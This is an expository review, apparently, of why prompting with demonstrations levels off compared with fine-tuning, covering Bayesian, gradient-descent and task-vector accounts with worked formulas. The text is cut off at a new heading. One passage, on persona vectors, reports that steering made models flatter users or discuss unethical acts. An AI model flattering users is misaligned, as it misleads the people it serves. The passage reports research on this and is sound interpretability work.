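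The parameters that Arora and colleagues fitted to Llama 3.1 8B offer some evidence from a real model. On the persona questions, P+ was between 0.53 and 0.63 for the base version and between 0.98 and 1.00 for the chat version. Guessing on a yes/no question gives 0.5, so the base model levelled off only a little above chance, while the chat model could reach or nearly reach 1. However, K was lower for the chat model (0.03 to 0.07) than for the base model (0.11 to 0.16), so each demonstration had less effect on the chat model.

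Arora and colleagues compare the two versions and conclude instead that chat training mostly lowers the prior of unwanted behaviour and leaves the model's knowledge of it intact. But the large difference in P+ for the personas suggests that chat training did more than that. It may have taught the model to answer such questions consistently in whatever character the prompt sets up. The difference could also be an artefact of the fit, because the base model's curves got worse with many demonstrations, and a law that can only rise towards its limit would represent such a decline as a low P+.

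Fine-tuning can also improve how a model uses evidence. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) studies a task in which a model recommends one of three flights to a simulated user in each of five rounds. The user has fixed but hidden preferences about price, duration, departure time and number of stops. After each recommendation, the model learns which flight the user wanted. An ideal assistant would use Bayes' rule to update its beliefs about the user's preferences.

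Without extra training, Gemma-2 9B agreed with the ideal assistant about a third of the time, no better than chance. A version fine-tuned on the flights users really wanted agreed 69 per cent of the time, and one fine-tuned on the ideal assistant's recommendations, including its mistakes, agreed 84 per cent of the time. This measure favours the model trained on those recommendations, but Tsvilodub and colleagues also found differences inside the models. They could read the ideal assistant's beliefs more accurately from the middle layers of the model trained on its recommendations. When they copied the activations that carry these beliefs into the other fine-tuned model, that model agreed with the ideal assistant more often.

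The two fine-tuned models were trained on the same task, so the better one had learned more about how to turn a user's choices into a recommendation. In the formulas above, that would be a larger K or a smaller α. The result also counts against any claim that ordinary models are already good Bayesian learners, because the untrained model had up to four examples of the user's choices in its prompt and made almost no use of them.

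### Where models depart from Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule makes exact predictions for data as simple as coin flips. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, gave models a series of flips and measured the probability they assigned to heads on the next one. All the models started with a bias towards heads. Telling the base models how often the coin landed on heads barely affected them, and they kept giving heads a probability of roughly 60 to 80 per cent. Three example flips clearly changed the estimates, and more flips moved them broadly as Bayes' rule requires. But even after 100 flips, Llama-3.1-8B had not fully matched the coin's bias.

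In one test, the coin's probability of heads fell from 75 per cent to 25 per cent after 50 flips. Ordinary Bayesian updating, which counts every flip equally, described the models' estimates poorly. A version in which older flips gradually lose influence fitted much better, in some cases almost perfectly. A learner that allowed for such a change in the coin would also have discounted old flips.

Fading evidence could produce a true plateau without any limit on P+. Suppose each blunt reply adds 0.5 to the log-odds of the curt expert and reduces the contribution of every earlier reply by a tenth. The total contribution can never exceed 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5. If the log-odds start at −4, they approach 1, and the probability levels off at 0.73, where each new demonstration only offsets what the old ones have lost. The plateau would then depend mainly on the last few dozen demonstrations, so replacing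 the earliest ones should have almost no effect.

The belief model of Bigelow and colleagues discounts evidence more mildly, since the total never stops growing, but the discount raises a similar problem. Their starting assumptions imply that evidence grows in proportion to n. They added the factor n^(−α) because earlier studies had found that models' predictions improve with prompt length according to a power law, and then chose α to fit the data. So Bayes' rule explains the S shape, but the rate at which the curve flattens comes from observation. The discount might have a Bayesian justification, because thirty replies by the same developer about the same kind of letter are not thirty independent pieces of evidence, and a good reasoner would count them for less. But someone would have to calculate α from that overlap before seeing the curve, which Bigelow and colleagues did not do.

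Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, go further and reject the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian. Their test uses data whose order carries no information, such as the results of patients in a drug trial. A model sees 50 results and predicts another. It then invents several more results, adds them to the prompt and predicts again. The invented results contain no new information, so a Bayesian's prediction would stay the same on average, which statisticians call the martingale property. Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 violated this property in some settings. Their predictions held steady over short runs of invented data but drifted over longer ones. The models' uncertainty also did not shrink with more data in the way Bayes' rule requires.

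Xie and colleagues had already seen something similar in their small transformers, where accuracy varied by 10 to 40 per cent depending on the order of the same four examples. These order effects rule out exact Bayesian inference over examples whose order shouldn't matter. They are a smaller problem for a theory of the average curve, because they can cancel out over many random prompts. Bigelow and colleagues note that their model fits averages better than individual responses. But a developer usually writes one prompt and uses it for every conversation, so the average may describe that prompt badly.

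Recent work casts doubt on whether the output follows the winning concept. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 70 billion weights. In one task, the models were given up to 50 film ratings by an unknown user and had to identify which of four types the user belonged to and predict the user's rating of another film. Larger models were better at identifying the type, but this did not reliably improve their predicted ratings. A model can apparently identify the right concept without its output following it. The blunt assistant would then plateau below P+, even after the demonstrations had left no doubt about the persona.

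Samanta and colleagues found that small models usually updated their estimates too little in response to coin flips, while larger ones often updated too much, giving probabilities close to 0 or 1 when the flips justified more moderate ones. The small models also gave noticeably different estimates when the same flips arrived one per turn in a conversation instead of all in one prompt, although a Bayesian would give the same estimate in both cases.

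The hardest part of the account to test is the set of concepts. Xie and colleagues and Arora and colleagues knew the concepts in their synthetic experiments because they had created them, but nobody has a list of the concepts in a real language model. Some tasks also seem to need more than selecting a concept the model has already learned. No model could have learned the invented function names in SMCalFlow beforehand, yet hundreds of extra demonstrations still raised accuracy on that task. One reply is that the relevant concept is more general, such as "a formal language that the examples define". That may be true, but if researchers can redefine the concepts after seeing a curve, the account can explain almost any result.

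Zhao and colleagues found that second-turn scores fell with single-turn demonstrations. If the demonstrations are evidence for a helpful assistant, the law of Arora and colleagues rules out such a fall, because more evidence can only bring the model closer to P+. The fall is consistent with the law if the demonstrations are evidence for a document in which every conversation ends after one answer. Both descriptions match the prompt, and the Bayesian account doesn't determine which of them the model has learned.

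## Examples as training steps: the implicit gradient descent account

Bayes' rule specifies what a model should conclude from its demonstrations, but not how its layers could compute it. In the implicit gradient descent account, each attention layer does something equivalent to a step of training on the demonstrations as the prompt passes through the network, without changing the stored weights. Prompting would then be a short version of fine-tuning, and it would level off because the number of layers limits the number of steps.

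### One attention layer as one training step

The account rests on a construction that von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, worked out for linear regression. Each demonstration pairs an input xᵢ with an output yᵢ, and the learner looks for a matrix W that turns inputs into outputs. The least-squares loss over N demonstrations is

L(W) = (1/2N) Σᵢ ‖Wxᵢ − yᵢ‖²

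One step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes W by

ΔW = (η/N) Σᵢ (yᵢ − Wxᵢ) xᵢᵀ

and so changes the prediction for a new input x by

ΔW x = (η/N) Σᵢ (yᵢ − Wxᵢ) × (xᵢ · x)

The last line has the form of an attention output. Each demonstration contributes a value, its current error yᵢ − Wxᵢ, weighted by the dot product of a key xᵢ and a query x. Ordinary attention would convert these dot products into positive weights that add up to one, but linear attention, a simplified version, uses them directly. Von Oswald and colleagues gave key, query and value matrices that make a single linear attention layer produce exactly this change. The layer subtracts from each yᵢ the amount by which the step would change the prediction for xᵢ, leaving W itself unchanged. The next layer can then reduce the remaining errors.

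Suppose the prompt contains two demonstrations of doubling, 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, and then gives 3 as the query. If W starts at 0 and η = 0.2, the first layer returns (0.2/2) × (2×3 + 4×6) = 3. The remaining errors on the demonstrations are 1 and 2, so the second layer adds (0.2/2) × (1×3 + 2×6) = 1.5, which brings the prediction to 4.5. A third layer brings it to 5.25. Each layer halves the remaining distance to the right answer, 6.

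### Why a fixed number of layers could cause a plateau

If the prompt held 1,000 demonstrations of doubling with the same mix of inputs, the sum in the first layer would be 500 times as large. But the layer also divides by N, so it would still return 3. Only another layer brings the answer closer to 6. With noisy data, extra demonstrations help at first because averaging over more of them makes the step more accurate, but they don't make the step longer.

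If each step removes 10% of the remaining error, 90% of the original error is left after 1 step, 12% after 20 and almost none after 200. These figures are the same for 10 demonstrations as for 10,000. Performance would therefore improve with more demonstrations while the steps become more accurate, then flatten at a level that depends on the number of layers.

Fine-tuning has no such limit. In the earlier example, training on 3, 30 and 300 blunt pairs took 5, 15 and 150 steps. If each step removes 10% of the remaining error, that leaves 59%, 21% and almost none of it. Part of the rise in a fine-tuning curve would then come from the extra steps, whatever the extra examples contain. Researchers could check this by training on 30, 300 and 3,000 examples with the same small number of steps each time. If the improvement depends on the number of steps, fine-tuning should level off too. Zhao and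 colleagues' experiment can't settle this, because the number of steps rose with the number of examples between 1,000 and 4,000.

The size of each step matters as much as the number of steps. If each of GPT-3's 96 layers removed 10% of the remaining error, only 0.004% would be left at the end, too little for anyone to notice a plateau. At 1% per layer, 38% would be left. The argument therefore works only if the steps are small or if few layers take them. An experiment by von Oswald and colleagues suggests that some layers serve other purposes. When they supplied inputs and outputs as separate tokens, as in ordinary text, a two-layer transformer matched one step of gradient descent instead of two, apparently because the first layer was used to copy each output next to its input.

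### Whether transformers really take such steps

The construction shows only that suitable weights exist. To test whether training finds them, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on regression tasks with ten demonstrations each. Its predictions matched those of one gradient step almost perfectly, even when the inputs were larger or smaller than in training. Its weights also matched the construction after a simple rescaling. They then applied the trained layer repeatedly to the same demonstrations, scaling down its output for stability. The loss kept falling for 50 rounds, as it does in gradient descent, so further steps helped without new examples. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that one gradient step is the best a single linear attention layer can do on such data.

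Deeper transformers, with two and five layers, did better than the account requires, outperforming two and five steps of plain gradient descent respectively. Plain gradient descent learns quickly along directions in which the inputs vary a lot and slowly along the others. The trained networks also transformed the inputs between steps in a way that reduces this imbalance.

*Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) reports an even larger advantage. Trained transformers converged about as fast as Iterative Newton, a method that uses information about the curvature of the loss. Plain gradient descent removes a fixed share of the error per step, whereas such a method roughly squares the share that is left. Starting from 90%, the remaining error would fall to 81%, 66%, 43%, 19%, 3% and 0.1% over six steps, and a seventh step would match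 128 steps of plain gradient descent. The paper claims only that transformers run something similar to this method. If so, a few dozen layers could do far more than a few dozen small corrections, which weakens the case that limited depth causes the plateau.

All these networks were trained only on regression. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, dispute that language models trained on ordinary text also learn in context by gradient descent. They point out that with LLaMA's vector length of 4,096, the construction would need key and query matrices in which more than 99.99% of the entries are zero, and LLaMA's real matrices are much less sparse. This difference is weaker evidence than it seems, because only certain products of the matrices have to match the construction, and matrices with fewer zeros can have the same products.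 They also object that the construction builds the factor η/N into the weights, although N, the number of examples, changes from prompt to prompt. But ordinary attention weights add up to one, so they already divide by roughly N.

A gradient averaged over a whole batch doesn't depend on the order of the examples. Shen and colleagues also argue that in-context learning does depend on it. When they gave LLaMA-7B the same eight demonstrations in ten different orders, its output probabilities varied more than those of models fine-tuned on the examples in different orders. This sensitivity to order rules out an exact match with batch gradient descent. An approximate match is still possible, since the attention mask makes order matter whatever the layers compute.

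Shen and colleagues then compared prompting with fine-tuning on four classification datasets. They either put one to eight demonstrations in the prompt or fine-tuned on them for 200 passes. The ten most probable next tokens overlapped less between a prompted and a fine-tuned model than between two prompts with the demonstrations in different orders. Fine-tuning on eight examples gave accuracies between 0.36 and 0.49. Fine-tuning needed 512 examples to reach 0.65 to 0.75, which they describe as comparable to prompting with far fewer. They suggest that the prompted model recognises the task and draws on what it already knows, which is close to the Bayesian account.

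This is good evidence that prompting differs from fine-tuning a whole model until it converges. But in the narrower gradient account, the layers take a few steps on a small model represented somewhere inside the network. Shen and colleagues tried to imitate that by training only the value matrix of one middle or one deep layer. They again got different results from prompting, but could not feasibly check every possible part of the network. They conclude that the equivalence is an open hypothesis.

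### A prompt as a change of weights

Dherin and colleagues avoid the question of which algorithm the layers run. Their theorem gives the exact change of weights that would replace a prompt, and it holds for any kind of attention. Let a be the vector that attention produces for some token without the demonstrations, and a* the vector it produces with them. If W is the first weight matrix of the feed-forward network, the change has to satisfy (W + ΔW)a = Wa*. The smallest change that does so is

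ΔW = W(a* − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Multiplying this by a cancels the ‖a‖² and leaves W(a* − a), the difference the demonstrations made. The matrix has rank one because every row is a multiple of aᵀ, so it has no effect on vectors at right angles to a.

For example, let W leave vectors unchanged, and suppose the demonstrations move one token's vector from (1, 0) to (1, 2). The formula gives a matrix that adds twice the first number to the second. This matrix has no effect on another token whose vector is (0, 1), even if the demonstrations would have changed that token's output too. The second token needs its own rank-one change.

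Later work extends the theorem to more realistic networks. In *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Innocenti and Achour (2025) cover every token position and block, including the normalisation steps, but they tested the result only on regression. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) covers blocks like those in Llama and Gemma. Each new token still needs its own weight change, and the calculation doesn't yield a single change that would replace the prompt for every query.

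Fine-tuning applies the same weight change to every token, while a prompt can have the effect of a different change for each. Prompts are more flexible in this way, so the theorem can't explain why fine-tuning improves further. A likelier reason is that training corrects measured errors. The difference between one change and many may also matter little in practice. Dherin and colleagues calculated the single weight change that best imitated a prompt across up to 100 queries. In a one-layer transformer trained on regression, this change also came close to matching the full prompt's effect on new queries.

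They also describe the effect of a growing prompt as gradient descent. Each added token alters the equivalent weights, and they write each alteration as a gradient step on a loss. As they acknowledge, this form is partly an algebraic identity. Any sequence in which Wᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢ + Gᵢ counts as gradient descent with learning rate h on the loss

Lᵢ(W) = −trace(GᵢᵀW) / h

Even a bank balance that changes by Gᵢ each day can be described as following gradient descent. The result is informative because Gᵢ here measures how much one more token changes the attention output. For linear attention with suitably chosen weights, these changes add up to one gradient step on the least-squares loss, as in von Oswald and colleagues' construction. But the theorem also holds for a network with random weights and a meaningless prompt, so it can't be used on its own to predict whether demonstrations will improve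 behaviour.

Their experiments add some evidence. They fine-tuned the feed-forward weights of a transformer trained on regression, using the examples from a prompt. Fine-tuning and the weight changes equivalent to the prompt reduced the error in similar ways and pointed in similar directions. As the prompt grew, the change in the equivalent weights from each new example shrank smoothly towards zero. This would make a curve flatten, but it doesn't determine the level at which the curve flattens. The equivalent weights could settle where the assistant is always blunt or where it is blunt 60% of the time.

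### The claim that updates saturate

Dutta, Ansari and Das (2025), in *Assessing the Limits of In-Context Learning beyond Functions using Partially Ordered Relation*, claim to have found a definite point at which extra demonstrations stop helping. They gave models up to 150 facts about which numbers are smaller than others, such as "1 < 2" and "2 < 3", or which numbers divide others, then asked them to judge statements involving larger numbers. Accuracy often levelled off or fell. GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy on divisibility, for instance, rose sharply up to about 40 demonstrations and then stabilised.

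To explain this, they write the effect of k demonstrations in linear attention as a sum of k rank-one matrices:

ΔW = Σᵢ (value of example i) × (key of example i)ᵀ

The rank of this sum, which is the number of independent directions in which it can act, cannot exceed k or the length d of the model's vectors. They conclude that demonstrations beyond the d-th add no new information.

The bound on the rank is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because a matrix can keep changing after its rank has stopped growing. With d = 1, the matrix is a single number and reaches its maximum rank with the first demonstration, but a slope estimated from 1,000 noisy examples is much more accurate than one estimated from a single example. The proof also relies on the false assumption that if a new demonstration vector is a combination of earlier ones, its rank-one matrix is a combination of their matrices.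 If u and v are earlier vectors and the new one is u + v, its matrix is uuᵀ + uvᵀ + vuᵀ + vvᵀ, and the earlier demonstrations supply only uuᵀ and vvᵀ.

The experiment Dutta and colleagues offer in support has a simpler explanation. They trained a small transformer on regression with 16-number inputs, and its error fell sharply up to 16 demonstrations, then levelled off. Any good learner would level off there, because solving for 16 unknown coefficients takes 16 equations. The vectors inside this transformer had 64 numbers, so if their length set the limit, the error should have levelled off at 64 demonstrations.

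The limit also doesn't match the results for large models. If the vector length d is 4,096 and each demonstration counts once, the limit is far above the 10 to 30 demonstrations at which instruction following levelled off. If each token counts separately, as the formula requires, the limit comes after about 150 of the short bank questions in Banking-77. But on several datasets with many labels, the accuracy of a Llama-2 model with vectors of that length was still rising at 2,000 demonstrations. Dutta and colleagues' fine-tuned models also levelled off, although the limit applies only to prompts.

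### How far transformers fall short of an ideal learner

A limit can also be gradual. Joo and Klabjan (2025), in *Technical Debt in In-Context Learning*, measured how efficiently small transformers use their examples, without assuming that they run any particular algorithm. They trained 12-layer transformers to predict points on noisy curves made of sine and cosine waves, with up to 50 examples in each training prompt and up to 100 in testing. For this task, they could calculate the predictions of an ideal learner, which applies Bayes' rule exactly and makes the smallest possible average error. They counted how many examples the transformers and the ideal learner each needed to reach the same accuracy.

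For easy targets, which took up to about 19 examples on average, the transformers needed at most 1.1 times as many examples as the ideal learner. The ratio rose to about 1.2 for harder targets and 1.45 for the hardest. The transformers did better than statistical methods that pick one type of curve and fit it when there were few examples, but worse when there were many. In that comparison, the transformers missed the more demanding targets in about a fifth of cases, even with three times as many examples as the best method needed.

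The transformers' error did keep falling as the prompt grew, so this was not a plateau in accuracy. What stopped shrinking, after only a few examples, was the distance between their predictions and the ideal learner's. Joo and Klabjan therefore split the avoidable error into two parts:

error after t examples = error of the ideal learner + excess risk

The excess risk is whatever the transformer adds to the smallest possible error. To show its effect, they assume that the ideal learner's error falls as C₁/√t and that the excess risk never drops below some value ε. The ideal learner reaches a target error q when C₁/√t = q, which takes C₁²/q² examples. The transformer has to bring the first part down to q − ε to make up for its excess risk, which takes C₁²/(q − ε)² examples. The transformer therefore needs at least this many extra examples:

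extra examples = C₁²/(q − ε)² − C₁²/q²

With C₁ = 1 and ε = 0.05, the numbers are approximately:

| Target error | Ideal learner | Transformer | Extra examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 11 | 16 | 5 |
| 0.20 | 25 | 44 | 19 |
| 0.10 | 100 | 400 | 300 |
| 0.06 | 278 | 10,000 | 9,722 |
| 0.05 | 400 | no finite number | no finite number |

This is the power law for a true plateau, where the excess risk is the constant that extra examples cannot remove. The networks in the experiment were still some way from that plateau. Under the same simplified formula, a ratio of 1.45 implies the excess risk was only about 17% of the target error.

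Joo and Klabjan call the inefficiency intrinsic to in-context learning, but their proof assumes that the excess risk stays above a fixed lower bound. They observed this in prompts up to about twice the training length, and in longer prompts the excess risk rose sharply. Larger networks and longer training prompts lowered the excess risk, but it still did not vanish as examples accumulated. The largest network they tried had only three times the standard number of layers and heads and three times the standard vector length. The right kind of training can probably reduce the lower bound a good deal, since it helped Dong and colleagues' MachineLearningLM gain more from extra rows.

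### What carries over to behaviour in large models

Excess risk offers a neat description of why behaviour levels off before task accuracy. Suppose an ideal learner recognises bluntness quickly, so that its error falls as e^(−t), while its error on a task with many unfamiliar details falls as 1/√t. Give the model an excess risk of 0.05 in both cases:

| Demonstrations | Error on bluntness | Error on the task |
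|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.057 | 0.50 |
| 30 | 0.050 | 0.23 |
| 1,000 | 0.050 | 0.08 |

Bluntness almost stops increasing after five demonstrations, while the task still improves after 30, even though the model has the same weakness in both cases. This description does not identify the source of the weakness. The 0.05 could come from too few internal steps, a persona that is not blunt enough, or trouble with long prompts. Researchers also can't measure the weakness directly, because nobody can calculate how an ideal learner would respond to a set of blunt replies.

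Zhao and colleagues' results count against the idea that prompting is a short version of fine-tuning. If it were, both methods should move the model in the same direction. But single-turn examples lowered scores on follow-up questions when they were in the prompt and raised them when they were used for fine-tuning. A short prompt also changed token probabilities mainly at the start of a reply, whereas fine-tuning changed them throughout. Examples in the prompt might still trigger some form of error correction inside the network, but its objective would have to differ from the loss that fine-tuning reduces.

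A weaker version of the account is only that the amount of step-by-step computation limits what a model gets from its demonstrations. Reasoning models can help test this because each token they write before answering allows another pass through the layers. Chung and colleagues found that such models generally gain more than ordinary chat models from extra demonstrations of reasoning. This fits the weaker version, although written reasoning also helps with such tasks for other reasons. To test it for a tone or a persona, researchers would need to give a reasoning model 10, 30 and 300 blunt replies, with written reasoning on and off, and see whether the reasoning raises the level at which bluntness settles.

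## Examples compressed into one direction: the task vector account

If a model condensed all the demonstrations in its prompt into a single vector before replying, it could gain little from extra ones even if it had many layers. According to the task vector account, this is roughly what happens. If the vector is a kind of average over the examples, each added example will change it less than the one before.

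### Extracting a vector and inserting it elsewhere

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, used prompts such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", where the model should answer "Yellow". They wanted to know whether the final arrow's vector already contains the whole task partway through the network. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Put the demonstrations in a prompt, followed by a dummy word such as "Plum" and an arrow, so that the result can't depend on the real question.
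2. Run the model and record the final arrow's vector after some layer L. This is the task vector.
3. Run the model again on "Corn →" alone, without demonstrations.
4. At layer L, overwrite the arrow's vector with the recorded one and let the remaining layers finish.

Anything the demonstrations contribute to the answer must then pass through that one vector. Hendel and colleagues chose L by trying different layers on separate questions, and one partway through the network worked best. They tested seven models on 18 simple tasks, such as translating a word or naming a country's capital. With the vector, the models kept about 80 to 90 per cent of the accuracy they had with the full prompt. With neither demonstrations nor vector, they reached only 10 to 20 per cent.

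In another test, the researchers left the demonstrations of one task in the prompt and inserted the vector of a different task. The demonstrations turned verbs into the past tense ("go → went"), and the vector came from examples like "go → going". The model followed the vector 95 per cent of the time, and 77 and 78 per cent of the time in two other pairs of tasks. The later layers therefore relied mainly on the vector, although they could still attend to the demonstrations.

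In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for the attention heads that carry this information. They averaged each head's output at the last token over many prompts for the same task. They then gave the model prompts with shuffled answers, replaced one head's output with its average from the unshuffled prompts, and measured how much this raised the probability of the right answer. In GPT-J, which has 448 heads, they kept the ten that helped most across all tasks. The function vector is the sum of those heads' average outputs.

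A task vector replaces the activation at one token, whereas a function vector is added to it. Todd and colleagues added the function vector about a third of the way through the network. On questions that the models could answer with ten demonstrations, this raised accuracy without demonstrations from 5.5 to 57.5 per cent in GPT-J and from 8.2 to 83.8 per cent in the largest Llama 2 model.

Activation steering usually relies on a contrast vector, the difference between two averages:

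contrast vector = average activation with the trait − average activation without it

The subtraction removes whatever the two sets of texts share, such as their topic or format. Researchers can make a contrast vector without demonstrations, by using replies to "be blunt" as one set and replies to "be polite" as the other. They can also adjust the vector's strength by multiplying it by any number before adding it.

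### Why an average would settle

Suppose each blunt reply in the prompt contributes a vector that reflects both its bluntness and incidental features, such as being about a cover letter. If these vectors vary around a common centre with scatter s, and the model weights them equally, the average of n examples typically lies s/√n from the centre. This distance is 0.32s at 10 examples, 0.18s at 30, 0.10s at 100 and 0.06s at 300. Most of the improvement comes within the first 10 to 30 examples, which is where Zhao and colleagues saw instruction following level off.

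The centre may also differ from the vector that would produce exactly the behaviour the developer wants. If the distance between them is b, then on average

squared distance from the ideal vector = b² + s²/n

Adding examples shrinks only the last term and leaves b² unchanged. With b = 0.3s, the squared distance is 0.19s² at 10 examples, 0.12s² at 30 and 0.10s² at 100, and it never falls below 0.09s².

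Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *From Compression to Expansion*, measured such scatter in real models. They recorded the last token's vector for 100 prompts per task and divided the scatter within each task by the distance between tasks. This ratio was lowest at the layer where task vectors work best, and it fell as they added demonstrations, as the averaging argument predicts. But they conclude from a theoretical analysis that extra demonstrations reduce the bias as well as the scatter. If so, b would also shrink for a while, and the curve would rise for longer than averaging alone implies.

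The weights may not be equal either. In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) altered one demonstration at a time and found that later ones generally had more influence on the task vector. If each demonstration had 10% less weight than the next, the average over even an endless prompt would be no steadier than an average of 19 equally weighted demonstrations, and its error would stay above 0.23s.

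### What a single blended demonstration can't express

Dong, Jiang and colleagues conjecture that an inserted task vector works like one demonstration blended from all the others. They derived this for small transformers with linear attention, where the vector performed about as well as a single ordinary demonstration. If x̄ is the weighted sum of the demonstrations' inputs and ȳ the weighted sum of their outputs, the prediction for a new input x is proportional to

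ȳ × (x̄ · x)

Every prediction is then a multiple of the same vector ȳ, and the question affects only the size and sign of the multiple. This is called a rank-one map. (The rank-one weight changes that reproduce a prompt's effect don't impose this limit, since each token can have a different one.)

Dong, Jiang and colleagues prove that such a map fails on almost any task that runs in both directions, such as changing "a" to "A" but "B" to "b". Suppose the map turns x into y and y back into x. Both outputs are multiples of ȳ, so y = cx for some number c. Applying the map twice multiplies x by c², but it must also return x, so c² = 1 and y can only be x or −x.

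They tested this prediction on a Llama model with 7 billion weights, using ten demonstrations. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with a separate one-way figure for each direction.

| Task | Vector, one way | Vector, both ways | Full prompt, both ways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower case and upper case | 91 and 99 | 55 | 100 |
| "Go" and "going" | 95 and 97 | 41 | 80 |
| Singular and plural | 78 and 89 | 51 | 76 |
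| English and French | 84 and 70 | 35 | 54 |

The task with upper and lower case is the clearest evidence, because the model solved it perfectly with the full prompt. With the vector, the model usually produced the right letter but could not determine its case. On the other tasks, the model also struggled with the full prompt, so some of its errors with the vector may be due to the difficulty of the task.

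The vector did well at copying letters (98 per cent) and at giving the opposites of adjectives (73 per cent, against 83 for the full prompt). Dong, Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the two exceptions in the proof, y = x and y = −x. The vector may also have done well on adjectives because "opposite" is a single familiar relation, which one vector could trigger in either direction. Real models have many nonlinear layers after the point where the vector is inserted, so the proof doesn't strictly apply to them.

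### Vectors that depend on the question

If one vector is too limited, a different vector for each question should reproduce the full prompt's effect more closely. Kwon, Choi and Sohn (2026), in *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, tested this on eight classification datasets. They measured how 30 demonstrations changed Llama-3.1-8B's final activation for 256 questions, then tried to predict that change for new questions.

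Adding the average change to every question gave an accuracy of 55.7 per cent, lower than the 63.5 per cent the model scored without any help. A linear formula that calculated a separate vector for each question gave 75.2 per cent. Small neural networks with 2 and 16 layers gave 77.7 and 79.4 per cent, and the full prompt gave 82.7 per cent. The vector came closer to reproducing the prompt's effect when it could vary more flexibly with the question.

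The fixed vector's poor score partly reflects where Kwon and colleagues added it. After the last layer, no further computation can respond to it, whereas Todd and colleagues found that function vectors work by triggering computation in later layers. Hendel and colleagues' method, which inserts a fixed vector at the best layer for each task, did much better but still fell short of the linear formula. Kwon and colleagues also varied the number of demonstrations:

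| Average accuracy (%) | 10 | 30 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector | 66.3 | 66.8 | 66.7 |
| Task vector | 70.0 | 70.8 | 69.4 |
| Separate vector for each question | 74.9 | 75.5 | 77.1 |
| Full prompt | 81.8 | 82.7 | 85.0 |

The fixed vectors had levelled off by 10 demonstrations, as the averaging argument predicts, but the full prompt gained another 3.2 points. So, at least in classification, a prompt can keep improving after any fixed vector extracted from it has levelled off.

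The vectors also captured less of the prompt's effect on longer texts. The linear formula recovered about 62 per cent of what the demonstrations added in classification, but only about a quarter in summarising news articles, even when the researchers applied it at every token. An assistant's replies are closer in length to a summary than to a one-word label, so the account may not explain their tone as well as it explains classification.

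### Constant traits and conditional rules

Some traits do seem to correspond to a single direction. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) presents software that takes a trait's description, generates prompts that encourage or discourage the trait, and computes a contrast vector from the replies. Adding the sycophancy vector to two models with 7 and 8 billion weights made them flatter users, and adding the "evil" vector made them talk about unethical acts. Anthropic's researchers also built vectors for milder traits such as politeness and humour.

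Such a direction can exist long before a model becomes a chat assistant. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) computed vectors from versions of a base model saved during pretraining and added them to the finished chat model. The earliest "evil" vector, taken after less than 2 per cent of the training text, raised a judge's score for that trait by 11 points, and later ones raised it by 15 to 44. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) suggests that such a direction gives access to a broad set of behaviours already stored in the weights. That would explain why one vector can change so much but can't add a behaviour the model never learned.

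Prompts and fine-tuning may both work through these directions. Anthropic's researchers found that system prompts encouraging a trait activated its vector before the reply began. Training data that activated the sycophancy vector most strongly produced the most sycophantic models. For a constant trait like bluntness, the two methods might differ mainly in how far they move the model. As examples are added, the prompt's effect would settle at their average, while further training could keep moving the model in the same direction.

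A conditional rule is harder to compress. Suppose the developer wants the assistant to be blunt with experts and gentle with beginners. We can code experts and blunt replies as +1, and beginners and gentle replies as −1. Linear attention over the full prompt multiplies the user's value by the reply's value within each demonstration, then averages the products. Both kinds of demonstration give a product of 1, so the average is also 1 and preserves the rule.

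Blending the demonstrations averages the users and the replies separately, then multiplies the two averages. With 15 experts and 15 beginners, both averages are 0, so their product is 0 and the rule is lost. With 20 experts and 10 beginners, both averages are 1/3 and their product is only 1/9. Adding more demonstrations in the same proportions doesn't change these values.

The result would be a lower plateau. Suppose the log-odds of a blunt reply start at −1 for experts and −3 for beginners, and the demonstrations can only shift both by the same amount, as steering does in Bigelow and colleagues' Bayesian model.

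| Shift in log-odds | Blunt with experts | Gentle with beginners | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 95% | 61% |
| 2 | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| 4 | 95% | 27% | 61% |

No shift can raise the average above 73 per cent. That limit depends on how differently the model already treats the two groups. If the developer wanted bluntness with everyone, a shift of 4 would succeed 84 per cent of the time, and a larger shift would succeed more often. Fine-tuning could learn either rule, so its advantage over prompting should be greater for the conditional rule.

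However, one vector can produce conditional behaviour if the model already has a concept that covers it. In Bigelow and colleagues' persona tests, a single vector made the persona's answer more likely whether that answer was "Yes" or "No". A model may be just as familiar with the idea of adjusting to the listener, as a good teacher does, so an arbitrary rule, such as being blunt only when a message mentions a colour, is a better test.

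*Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that the vector for a trait such as assertiveness changes with the persona the model has adopted. A bluntness vector taken from the default assistant could therefore work less well when the prompt has set up another persona.

The experiments described here don't compare plateaus for constant and conditional behaviour. Researchers could prompt a model with 10, 30, 100 and 300 demonstrations each of general bluntness, the rule about experts and the rule about colours, and fine-tune it on the same sets. If all three prompted curves levelled off at the same height, that would count strongly against the task vector account.

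### Whether a limit on the vector limits the prompt

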